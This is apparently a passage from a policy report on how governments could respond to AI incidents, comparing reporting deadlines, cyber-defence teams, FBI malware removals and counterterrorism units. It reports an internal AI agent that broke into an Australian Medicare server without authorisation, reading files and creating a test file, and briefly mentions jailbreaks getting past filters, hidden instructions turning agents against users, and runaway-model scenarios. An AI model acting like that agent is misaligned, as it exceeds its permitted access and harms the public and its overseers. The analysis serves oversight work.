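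Other dangerous industries also report near misses. In 2024 a Connecticut nuclear plant told its regulator that a secondary containment barrier had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would fail. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Ortega's definition adds a clearer test of what to report. An engineer at an AI company may not know whether flooding a water plant's network with traffic could plausibly lead to serious harm, but he can check whether a written claim has turned out to be false.

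A company could limit what it has to report by claiming little. To prevent this, Ortega suggests that the government review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But this partly brings back the OECD's problem, since the engineer again has to judge what counts as unacceptable.

In the rapid response phase, the developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. It could use an emergency phone line or an inbox monitored around the clock, and would briefly describe the events, their effects and what it has done so far. The deadline is similar to those in other industries. American nuclear plants must report incidents within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, and biological laboratories have 24 hours to report an organism's escape.

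The agency then coordinates containment if the incident requires it. Ortega's historical examples suggest that a state acts fastest when it already controls what it needs to stop. On September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration closed American airspace within an hour of the first crash, using the air traffic control system it runs every day. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor took about 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation. No government has anything like air traffic control for AI models.

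In the last phase, which Ortega calls hardening defences, the agency could demand documents, logs and access to the model, including some access to its internal workings, to find out why the incident happened. It could then require every relevant developer to improve its security, not only the one whose model the attacker used.

Ortega illustrates the regime with an invented attack on an electricity grid, in which someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to the grid operator's employees. The developer notices and phones the agency six hours later. The agency warns the operator and gives the attacker's internet addresses to the police. Twenty days later it starts an investigation, finds that the attacker used a new jailbreak to get past the model's filter, and orders all developers to test for it before releasing a model.

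This example goes well because the developer spots the misuse in time and the attacker doesn't switch models. Ortega leaves open how hard companies should look for misuse, whether the regime should cover open-weight models, and whether the agency would have the skills to investigate. The proposed regime would therefore deal well with the first half of the hospital attack but hardly at all with the second. Ortega also gives one agency the power to investigate and to impose changes, whereas American aviation splits those powers between an investigative board and a regulator. Aviation's arrangement seems better for AI too, since companies tell less to a body that can punish them.

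### The people who take the call

Wasil and colleagues use the term "escalation" for what happens between the arrival of a warning and the government's response. A junior official might receive an alarming report about a model and not know whom to tell, or might tell a senior official who doesn't understand why it matters and dismisses it. In either case, the government has the information it needs but doesn't act on it.

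The AI Emergency Response Unit they propose would receive such reports. They suggest modelling it on the White House's pandemic preparedness office and staffing it with AI specialists and people from risk management, emergency planning and defence. Between emergencies, the unit would write and rehearse plans for particular crises. Each plan would specify what triggers it and list phone numbers for the right people at agencies, AI developers and cloud companies. In the hospital case, a good plan would have named the person who decides when to close the account.

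The unit could use an existing hotline. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the government could put people with AI training on a line such as CISA's or the FBI's, and a hospital would probably call one of these anyway. The resident inspectors would also attend the AI companies' meetings. Ortega notes that the American nuclear regulator has kept at least two of its staff at every plant since Three Mile Island.

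With the right access, an inspector could check a hospital's report against the developer's account records the same morning, which would shorten the first two steps considerably. The inspector would lose track of the criminal as soon as the criminal switched to an open-weight model. Wasil and colleagues want inspectors and monthly interviews with researchers at the three to five leading companies mainly so that the government hears early about dangerous new abilities, but monthly interviews are too infrequent to catch a sudden attack.

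Wasil and colleagues argue that the government can do little once a model's weights are out, so most of its preparation should go into preventing their release or theft. This seems right for a model that could help design a pandemic, but it is too pessimistic for the hospital attack, where the team can still warn the remaining hospitals and look for the criminal.

### Reporting deadlines and the Medicare breach

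Legislators have already adopted part of this programme, mainly the duty to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, allows 72 hours.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act gives providers of "high-risk" AI systems 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Mengesha and colleagues write that the article has applied since August 2, 2026. But the National Law Review reports that amendments that took effect in late July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical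 devices. Since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

Most frontier models are not high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, because that category depends on what people use a system for, such as hiring. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but sets no fixed deadline.

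An Australian case from 2026 tests these deadlines. On June 18 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it found that it could make the Medicare server run its instructions without a password. It read program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

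Nobody intended this breach, so it was not misuse, but a report of misuse would have had to go from the company to the government in the same way. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face intrusion, and it told Australia on September 10. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an article on a blog that tracks such incidents, reports OpenAI's explanation that it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could send a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to the article.

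The table shows when OpenAI would have had to report if each deadline had applied and its clock had started on August 12.

| Rule | General deadline | Notice due |
|---|---|---|
| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours | August 13 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | August 15 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | August 27 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | August 27 |
| What OpenAI did | None | September 10 |

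Any of them would have brought the warning forward by two to four weeks, but none would have shortened the 55 days between the break-in and August 12, because the company hadn't noticed the break-in during that time.

They also probably would not have applied. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and a breach that exposed no patient records probably falls outside it. Ortega's regime covers only models that a company has released to the public, and this agent had not been released. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents and would welcome a duty to report them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report that draws on Reuters.

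The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency's security centre worked around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They did not confirm the flaw until September 15. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, that same day, and first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, twelve days after the email. Information Age found that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. In a real attack on hospitals, these delays would have mattered as much as the company's.

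In November 2026 the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it plans a regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. The recommendation itself, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news story republished by HeadTopics, adds that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which should help, but that the deadline's length is still unclear.

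The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for people who could do the work. Mengesha and colleagues make the same objection to the American and European laws, which require reports but do not specify what the state must be able to do with them.

### Choosing what to prepare

No government can prepare for everything, so national risk planners usually rank threats by likelihood and damage and prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly for AI, because experts' forecasts of its progress differ enormously. Ranking also failed in Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020 but the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues' method, published in August 2026, identifies response functions that would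 be useful in many different crises, without relying on forecasts.

Each of the 65 functions is an action on a target. The actions follow the usual phases of responding to a computer incident. Four of the eleven targets come from the AI supply chain, and the other seven are things a government may need to act on in an emergency.

The scenarios belong to four classes: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control over an AI system, and concentration of power. Within each class, the researchers vary three yes-or-no features, which gives eight combinations. They look for a scenario that fits each combination and choose the most severe if several fit. For cyberattacks, the features are whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few people have access to the AI ability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. For loss of control, one feature is whether AI has begun to improve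 itself. For biological attacks and concentration of power, one is whether the user has authority to use the AI in that way.

The purpose is to make any bias in the selection visible. Twelve of the 15 national emergency scenarios that the American government drew up involved terrorism, which skewed its list of what the country needed. Mengesha and colleagues admit that choosing the features also takes judgment, but a critic can at least see which ones they chose.

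Raters then consider every function in every scenario. They answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this function? If not, the rater leaves the rest blank.
- Deployable (D): could a competent government improvise it in time, without having prepared?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically replace it?

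They also give two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) ranges from a negligible effect to a major change in the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) measure the harm the function itself does, from financial and operating costs alone to severe damage to other people. Each scenario has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

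A government can then count the scenarios in which a function passes a given test. The no-regret count includes every scenario where A is yes, E is at least 2 and X is at most 2, meaning that the function helps without doing severe harm. The insurance count includes every scenario where N is yes, E is at least 2 and S is at least 2, meaning that the function helps and has no substitute in a crisis that is at least a global catastrophe.

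The following small matrix is invented. It rates three functions in three scenarios, with N written as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Response function | Hospital attack (S = 1) | Engineered pathogen already spreading (S = 2) | Runaway model on rented servers (S = 3) | No-regret count | Insurance count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring agencies and companies together | N 0, E 2, X 1 | N 1, E 2, X 1 | N 1, E 2, X 1 | 3 | 2 |
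| Shut off a deployed model | N 0, E 2, X 2 | Not applicable | N 1, E 3, X 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Shut down whole data centres | N 0, E 1, X 3 | Not applicable | N 1, E 3, X 3 | 0 | 1 |

Bringing people together helps in all three scenarios and does little harm, so its no-regret count is 3. Its insurance count is 2, which excludes the hospital attack because that is only a national crisis and other measures could replace the meeting.

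Shutting off the deployed model helps somewhat against the hospital attacker until he changes models, and does moderate harm to honest users, which gives it a no-regret count of 1. Against the runaway model it is highly effective but does severe harm, so that scenario adds to its insurance count but not to its no-regret count. Shutting down data centres has a no-regret count of 0 and an insurance count of 1. A government that used only the no-regret rule would never prepare to shut down data centres, and would badly need that ability in the worst case.

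Neither count uses D, which determines when the work has to happen. If officials cannot improvise a function during the crisis, they have to build it beforehand.

In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues judged that a government could not easily improvise 12 of the 13 functions they rated. The shortfall was worst for loss of control, where 62 percent of the cases they rated called for a function that the government could not improvise. The figure was 57 percent for concentration of power, 38 percent for biological attacks and 36 percent for cyberattacks.

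Coordination functions, such as getting institutions to act and working with other countries, ranked highest under most of the rules the researchers tried. The exception was a rule that counted only functions able to change the course of the crisis. Under that rule, getting institutions to act passed in 4 percent of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model passed in 32 percent, more than any other function.

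This is weak evidence, since the researchers made the few ratings themselves and had no past examples for many functions. They say the results are tentative. A full matrix of 65 functions and 28 scenarios has 1,820 cells, so completing it properly would require a large panel of experts.

The two main findings also depend partly on the definitions. Meetings require few resources and help a little in any crisis, so coordination would rate well under a no-regret rule no matter who did the rating. The researchers infer from the loss-of-control scenarios, some of which needed 12 of the 13 functions, that a single gap could defeat the whole response. But they count a function as necessary if other necessary measures depend on it, which makes almost every function in a long chain of dependent steps necessary. A real team with a gap might still limit the damage.

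The method also measures only what a government would need, not what any particular government has or when it should start spending. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two cheap steps that can begin now: naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, and checking that officials have working contacts at AI companies, software suppliers and allied regulators. Neither step depends much on the pilot's numbers. Services Australia could have saved most of two weeks if OpenAI had known whom to phone and that person had known whom to tell.

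## What cyber-defence teams teach

Governments have had teams that respond to computer attacks since 1988, and most of the computers they protect belong to somebody else. The teams play three roles. A coordinator passes information between people who can fix a problem but has no power to give orders. A public defender is a state agency that helps protect other organisations' networks. An intervener enters computers it doesn't own and changes what is on them. An AI response team could play any of these roles, but entering other people's computers requires far more legal authority than passing on a warning.

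### The Morris worm and the first coordinator

On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It spread across the early internet by exploiting flaws in common software and guessing passwords. Morris apparently meant no damage, but the worm kept infecting the same machines until they were too slow to use. The usual estimate, little better than a guess, is that it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online.

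Programmers at Berkeley and MIT analysed the worm and wrote fixes within a day or two. Getting the fixes to everyone else was harder. Many administrators had disconnected their machines for safety, which also cut off their email, and nobody had a list of whom to phone. A friend of Morris sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm on the first night, but the network was working so badly that they arrived too late to help.

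Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon agency that had funded much of the internet's development, arranged for a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute was already a federally funded research centre, an independent body that does sensitive work for the government. This let the team build its basic abilities within several months, according to *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023), a set of recommendations by NAIAC, the committee that advises the president on AI.

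The CERT has no authority over anyone's computer. When somebody reports a software flaw, its staff contact the maker, help arrange a fix and warn users. They put pressure on the maker mainly through publicity, normally publishing the flaw 45 days after the first report even if the maker has done nothing.

An AI coordinator of this kind would be cheap and would need little new law. It could have given OpenAI someone to phone about the Medicare breach, and it could tell one developer about a jailbreak that another had found. But it could not make a reluctant company cooperate, and it would be nearly useless if the company's own leaders were misusing its AI.

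### Public defenders

CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) act against threats as well as passing on reports. CISA scans the internet-facing systems of organisations that sign up, warns them about flaws that attackers are already using, and sends staff to help after a break-in. The NCSC, which opened in 2016 as part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, asks hosting companies to take down fraudulent websites and runs a filter that stops public bodies' computers from connecting to known malicious addresses.

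Like CISA, the NCSC generally cannot order a private hospital or company to repair its systems. CISA's directives to federal civilian agencies have become stricter, and in June 2026 it set them deadlines as short as three days for the most dangerous flaws. Its power over private firms is narrower. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena an internet provider for the identity of a customer whose vulnerable equipment supports critical infrastructure, so that it can warn the customer. A similar power could be useful to an AI team. In the hospital attack described earlier, the most useful information in the developer's records was the list of the next eleven targets. A power to obtain only that information would be much less intrusive than a power to read every customer's conversations.

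But warnings often fail. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, which locked computers and demanded payment, disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office later found that the health service's digital agency had told trusts in March and April to install the patch that would have protected them. Even a well-informed government cyber-defence team depends on staff in each hospital having time to act on its warnings.

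Defending the targets helps whichever model the attacker uses. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to break into devices in February 2026. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check, and better passwords would probably have stopped the attacker.

### Reaching into other people's computers

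Some harmful programs stay on machines whose owners never respond to warnings. A state that wants to remove them has to do so itself.

Outside the United States, this is partly the work of Cyber Command, the US military's cyber force. In autumn 2020, according to American press reports, it attacked TrickBot, a criminal network of at least a million hijacked computers, by sending them a false setting that cut them off from their controllers. The criminals soon recovered some of what they had lost. Microsoft used an ordinary civil court order against the same network that October, so even here a private company did part of the work. Cyber Command also sends teams to look for intruders on allied governments' networks, but at those governments' invitation.

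Inside the United States, the FBI has done this kind of work under court warrants. Its first big operation came after hackers used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software in early 2021 to break into thousands of servers and leave "web shells", small programs that let them return later. Many owners removed the web shells after public warnings, but hundreds did not. A federal court in Houston let the FBI connect to those servers through the web shells, copy each shell as evidence, and command the server to delete it.

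The Justice Department has announced several such operations since:

| Operation | What the FBI did | Machines affected |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange servers, April 2021 | Deleted web shells | Hundreds in the United States |
| Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, announced January 2024 | Deleted malware from home and small-office routers and blocked it from reconnecting | Hundreds in the United States |
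| Russian military intelligence, announced February 2024 | Deleted malicious files from routers and blocked remote access | Hundreds |
| Flax Typhoon, another Chinese group, September 2024 | Took over the hackers' control system and sent commands that disabled the malware | More than 200,000 worldwide |
| PlugX, a Chinese spying tool, August 2024 to January 2025 | Sent the malware its own command to delete itself | About 4,258 in the United States |

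A change to the federal rules on search warrants made these operations practical. Until December 2016, a judge could usually approve a search only within their own district, which was unworkable for malware on machines all over the country. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now lets a single judge approve remote searches when hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts, or when someone has used technology to hide a computer's location. Agents must make reasonable efforts to tell the owners, but can do so afterwards and electronically.

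Senator Ron Wyden tried to stop the change in 2016, warning that one warrant could let the government hack thousands or millions of devices. The FBI enters the machines of victims rather than suspects, and nobody argues the victims' side before the judge. The rule also covers searching, seizing and copying, so using it to delete a file or change a router's settings stretches it. The government can answer that removing an intruder's tool is a kind of seizure, but that argument gets weaker the more the FBI repairs. A mistaken command could also damage a victim's equipment, such as a hospital's email server, so the FBI tested its commands on the relevant router models before the Volt Typhoon operation.

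The FBI has been fairly restrained so far. In 2021 it deleted the web shells but did not patch the servers or look for other malware, so the owners were still vulnerable. In the Volt Typhoon case, the protection it gave routers disappeared if the owner restarted them, and security researchers reported later in 2024 that the group was rebuilding its network. These operations therefore help owners who use the extra time to secure their systems.

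A similar warrant could probably let the FBI remove a stolen model, or a harmful AI agent, from hijacked computers, but it would be harder to carry out. In the earlier cases, the FBI knew which files to look for, and some of the malware had a command for deleting itself. An agent that writes its own tools may leave different files on every machine. The rule also rightly gives no grounds for entering the computer of someone who has lawfully downloaded an open-weight model and broken into nothing. Intervention can therefore clean up particular machines after an attack, but it will not take a published model out of circulation.

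### Two designs for an AI coordinator

The NAIAC recommendations of October 2023 proposed an AI Lead Rapid Response Team modelled on CERT. The Commerce Department would be the lead sponsor, with support from agencies such as Defense or Energy, and the team would sit in an existing federally funded research centre. Companies could share trade secrets with such a centre and intelligence agencies could share classified material, so the same staff could deal with both commercial products and biological threats.

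NAIAC gave the team six activities. The team would keep an up-to-date list of alerts and risks peculiar to AI and help others respond to them. It would also help developers test their systems, agree on standards with industry and universities, develop training for federal employees, identify research priorities, and work with foreign partners when told to. Only the first is really emergency response. The examples also range widely, from deepfake videos and leaks of users' information to the stability of financial markets. A small team with all these duties would probably spend most of its time on standards and training because, unlike emergencies, those produce steady work.

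The later, more focused proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), adapts the way security researchers report software flaws. It deals with "dual-use" abilities, meaning here things a model can do that pose a serious risk to the public but may also help to protect it. The scheme covers abilities found in testing, so it could start working before anyone had misused them.

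The process has four steps:

1. A "finder", such as a developer or an independent researcher, discovers evidence that a model has a dangerous ability.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator inside the government, either because the law requires it or voluntarily.
3. The coordinator decides which reports matter and passes them to "defenders", agencies grouped by type of risk, each group with a named lead.
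4. The defenders analyse the ability and prepare for it with the companies, ideally well before the public hears of it.

In one of the paper's examples, testers find before release that a model is good at attacking computers. The government and the developer then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure while few other people have access to it. This response suits the roughly four months that usually pass before open-weight models catch up. In a second example, somebody improves a freely available tool for designing biological molecules so that it gives real help with pathogens. Nobody can withdraw the tool, so the government tracks progress in the field and gradually develops countermeasures, which takes much longer than four months.

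The design depends on people agreeing on what to report. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained independently that definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. Under vague definitions, a company afraid of being punished for not reporting may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one unsure of its legal protection may report nothing. The paper proposes a common vocabulary for reporting and ranking abilities, but assumes that someone will develop reliable tests.

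The proposal also assumed a reporting requirement that no longer exists. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to give the government their test results, and O'Brien and colleagues wanted to strengthen it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Without a replacement, the coordinator would hear mainly from companies that chose to report.

### Gold Eagle

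On July 14, 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, under Executive Order 14409. It does not investigate misuse of AI or receive reports of what new models can do, but it is the largest recent test of whether a coordinator without powers of command can keep up with AI.

AI tools can now find so many flaws that software maintainers struggle to read the reports, many of which describe the same flaw or one that isn't real. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes how Gold Eagle takes in these reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the standards for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, a web platform that the CERT Coordination Center, the successor to the 1988 team, has run since 2020. Coordinators then contact the software's maker, the maker writes a patch, and users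 have to install it. According to the National Law Review, only the first stage, which uses frontier models to sort the reports, is new.

The Treasury Department leads the Gold Eagle cybersecurity initiative, with CISA and the Pentagon. The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before", but participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot order software makers or the unpaid programmers who maintain widely used tools to patch anything. Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* argues that CISA's three-day deadline for federal agencies will change behaviour more than Gold Eagle will, because those agencies have to obey it.

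A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked security experts what they thought, and most were doubtful. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that the CERT Coordination Center did not have the money for enough analysts. Reports might then wait weeks or months to be read, while attackers can now turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. She also doubted that Gold Eagle could prevent duplicate searching, since researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. Dan Lorenc, the head of the security firm Chainguard, thought that the checking stage was already a bit outdated, because organisations had become much better at telling real flaws from false ones generated by AI.

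Her most worrying objection is that a database of serious, unfixed flaws is an obvious target for criminals and foreign spies, who would otherwise have to break into many separate companies and projects to collect them. There is some precedent in WannaCry, which spread with the help of a hacking tool that researchers trace to the NSA. The agency had kept the underlying flaw to itself until the tool got out. An AI response team that collected jailbreaks and tests of dangerous abilities would have the same problem and would need to decide how much to keep in one place.

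Several of the experts also disliked the choice of Treasury. Large banks were among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos, so the department has some reason to be involved, but it has little experience dealing with software makers. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, an AI coding security firm, would rather rebuild CISA's staff and partnerships, and said that private companies were already coordinating fixes well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have started their own schemes.

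The experts were less critical of the last stage. The government knows more than software makers do about which industries interest foreign hackers, so it can tell software makers which flaws to fix first. It can also help operators of old industrial systems find other protection when no patch exists. Lorenc called this "a really important role for the government". It is much closer to CISA's ordinary work in public cyber-defence than to anything that requires a new AI platform.

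There is still little evidence of Gold Eagle's results. In August, CISA published a fact sheet that clarified how reports move into VINCE and confirmed that the agency was helping to run the programme. Moussouris had urged the government to record a baseline so that people could later judge whether Gold Eagle had helped, but as of late November 2026 there appear to be no public figures on how many flaws it has helped to fix or how quickly. Some of the work is necessarily secret, and four months is a short time. Still, a count of patches would reveal little to an attacker, and without one the public can't check the White House's claims about speed.

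### How far the analogy holds

A software flaw is a mistake, and a patch removes it without taking away anything users want. A model's ability to find flaws is usually part of what makes it good at programming, so a developer can't simply patch it out. The developer can only put safeguards around the ability, and users of an open-weight model can remove those safeguards.

This changes what a coordinator can achieve by publishing. The CERT Coordination Center's 45-day deadline works because a software maker facing publicity will usually write a patch that users can install. If a coordinator announced that an open-weight model gives good advice on growing viruses, the publisher could do little about the copies already in use, and people looking for such advice would know which model to try. O'Brien and colleagues were right to put private warning first. But without the threat of publication,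 the coordinator loses its best means of pressure and has to rely more on companies' goodwill or on a legal duty.

The comparison works better for jailbreaks of hosted models, which developers can fix. It also works for the computers that an AI might attack, since their owners can patch them as usual. It fits biology worst, because the closest thing to a patch is a vaccine, which takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

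Misuse of a hosted AI model is in one respect easier to stop than a worm, because the model normally has a developer who can close an account within minutes. Nobody could switch off the Morris worm once it was loose, and even Morris could only send advice. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped new copies of WannaCry by accident, when he registered a web address he had found in its code. A coordinator who can reach the right person at an AI developer may therefore contain an attack faster than the CERT could have in 1988. A later section covers whether a government can legally order an unwilling developer to close an account.

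Stopping the model may not be enough if it has been acting as an agent on other systems. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed this problem at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they found several weaknesses in ordinary methods. Security software that watches networks and logins may miss the hidden instructions that made an agent act against its user. Disconnecting one infected computer, the standard first step, may fail because the agent also has access to email, cloud storage and other services. Investigators may not be able to reproduce what happened, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

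The participants suggested revoking all the passwords and digital keys an agent holds, and keeping better records of its reasoning and actions. Both are sensible, but a response team cannot do either alone. The company running the agent has to keep a list of the agent's keys before an attack. Even a team with all the skills of a good CERT might find that nobody had kept the records it needed.

### Trust and the 2015 sharing law

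All of this depends on companies sharing information with the team. A company may worry that if it shares details of an attack, customers will sue, regulators will use the details against it, or cooperation with rivals will break antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these worries by protecting companies from liability when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other, and by exempting the information from public disclosure. The law is separate from the agency CISA, which has the same initials.

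The law was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Congress used a temporary spending bill to extend it to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). It had already lapsed twice. The first lapse began on September 30, 2025, and lasted six weeks, until Congress ended a government shutdown. The second lasted a few days at the start of February 2026. A longer renewal has support in both parties, and the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, refuses to accept a long renewal unless it also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

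The damage so far seems small. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen much change, though he thought the uncertainty might have put off organisations new to sharing. Security companies have exchanged information for years and their staff know each other, so they can keep sharing through a legal gap of a few weeks. AI developers have much less history of sharing with the government and probably need the legal certainty more.

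The law also fits AI imperfectly. Daniel believes that its definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but wants Congress to add newer threats such as illicit distillation. A warning that a model can help with a biological weapon would be harder to fit in, because it isn't a sign of a cyber threat. Companies would therefore need separate protection for many of the reports in O'Brien and colleagues' scheme. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), a post on a small blog about government, reports that experts consulted by GAO also attributed companies' reluctance to share information about AI tools to uncertainty about liability.

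Trump administration officials urged agencies at a White House meeting in autumn 2026 to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so that AI developers would report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report that relays Bloomberg. A month earlier, the same task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, a narrower House bill would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber and AI incidents. The board would have no power to punish anyone, and nobody would face liability on the basis of its findings.

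Liability protection is better when it covers only the sharing of information about an incident. A company that also escapes liability for the incident itself has less reason to prevent the next one. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies when they share information but leaves them liable for careless security, and an AI team could offer developers the same terms.

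## What counterterrorism and nuclear response units teach

Cyber-defence teams get plenty of practice because people attack computer networks every day. An attack with an engineered virus may happen once in several decades, or never, so a team that prepares for one needs a different model. Counterterrorism and nuclear response units are the obvious candidates because they also deal with rare, severe and deliberate harms. They depend heavily on secret intelligence because people who plan such attacks try to hide, and a government must discover the plan beforehand to prevent the attack.

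Wasil and colleagues draw on counterterrorism partly because its planners must prepare without knowing what form an attack will take or when it will come. They also think intelligence agencies could help before anyone misuses a model. For example, agencies might intercept messages between foreign officials discussing how to steal a powerful new system, while the company still has time to lock down its data centre.

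The United States splits this work between analysts, investigators and scientists, who belong to different organisations and have quite different powers.

### Analysts who may not give orders

In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a visa for the United States. The government did not add him to its watchlist until late August 2001, less than three weeks before he helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. Failures like this led to the creation of the National Counterterrorism Center, whose job is to combine what different agencies know.

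Before the National Counterterrorism Center existed, the CIA and the FBI gave the president separate assessments of the terrorist threat, and White House staff had to reconcile them, according to the centre's undated guide, *Today's NCTC*. A small predecessor opened in May 2003, almost 20 months after the September 11 attacks, with about three dozen borrowed staff, and became part of the centre the following year. By 2018 the centre had about 1,000 people, including contractors and staff on loan from other agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC)* (2018).

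The centre can read terrorism intelligence from home and abroad. It keeps the government's main database of known and suspected international terrorists, which officials use to build the no-fly list and vet visa applicants. Its analysts don't run spies, which the centre regards as an advantage because other agencies see them as impartial.

Under the U.S. Code's *National Counterterrorism Center* section, the centre's director can draw up plans that involve diplomats, soldiers and police, and can assign each agency a role, but "may not direct the execution of counterterrorism operations". An agency that disputes its role can take the matter to the Director of National Intelligence and then to the president. The centre may receive intelligence on purely domestic terrorism, but does not lead the analysis of it.

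Even with all this access, the centre missed Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who boarded a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009 with a bomb in his underwear. The bomb failed to go off properly. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria a month earlier, and his name was in the centre's database but not on the no-fly list. Investigators found that several agencies had not passed on identifying details they held. The centre then created a group to pursue faint connections between reports. By late 2013 its database listed about 1.1 million people, roughly twice as many as in 2009.

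An AI response team with similar powers could match a developer's account records with a hospital's report of an attack. It would then have to ask the FBI to find the attacker and ask the developer to close the account. It would also miss anything the companies and agencies failed to send it.

### Investigators and scientists on call

Joint terrorism task forces question suspects, run informants, carry out searches and make arrests, which the centre may not do. The FBI set up the first in New York in 1980 and now leads about 200, which bring its agents together with local police and officers from other federal agencies. Local officers on a task force get security clearances and federal powers, so a city detective can read classified reports and follow a case into another state.

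Task forces need a court's approval to search a home or tap a phone, and may not investigate people solely for what they say or believe. But FBI rules allow a preliminary look at someone, called an assessment, without any evidence of a crime. San Francisco withdrew its police from the task forces in 2017 and Portland, Oregon, did the same in 2019, partly because their surveillance rules were stricter than the FBI's.

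A task force on AI misuse could have an engineer who understands model logs work directly with the agent who applies for the warrant. The agencies would then have much less to explain to each other. But a task force usually starts from a lead, so someone else has to notice the misuse first.

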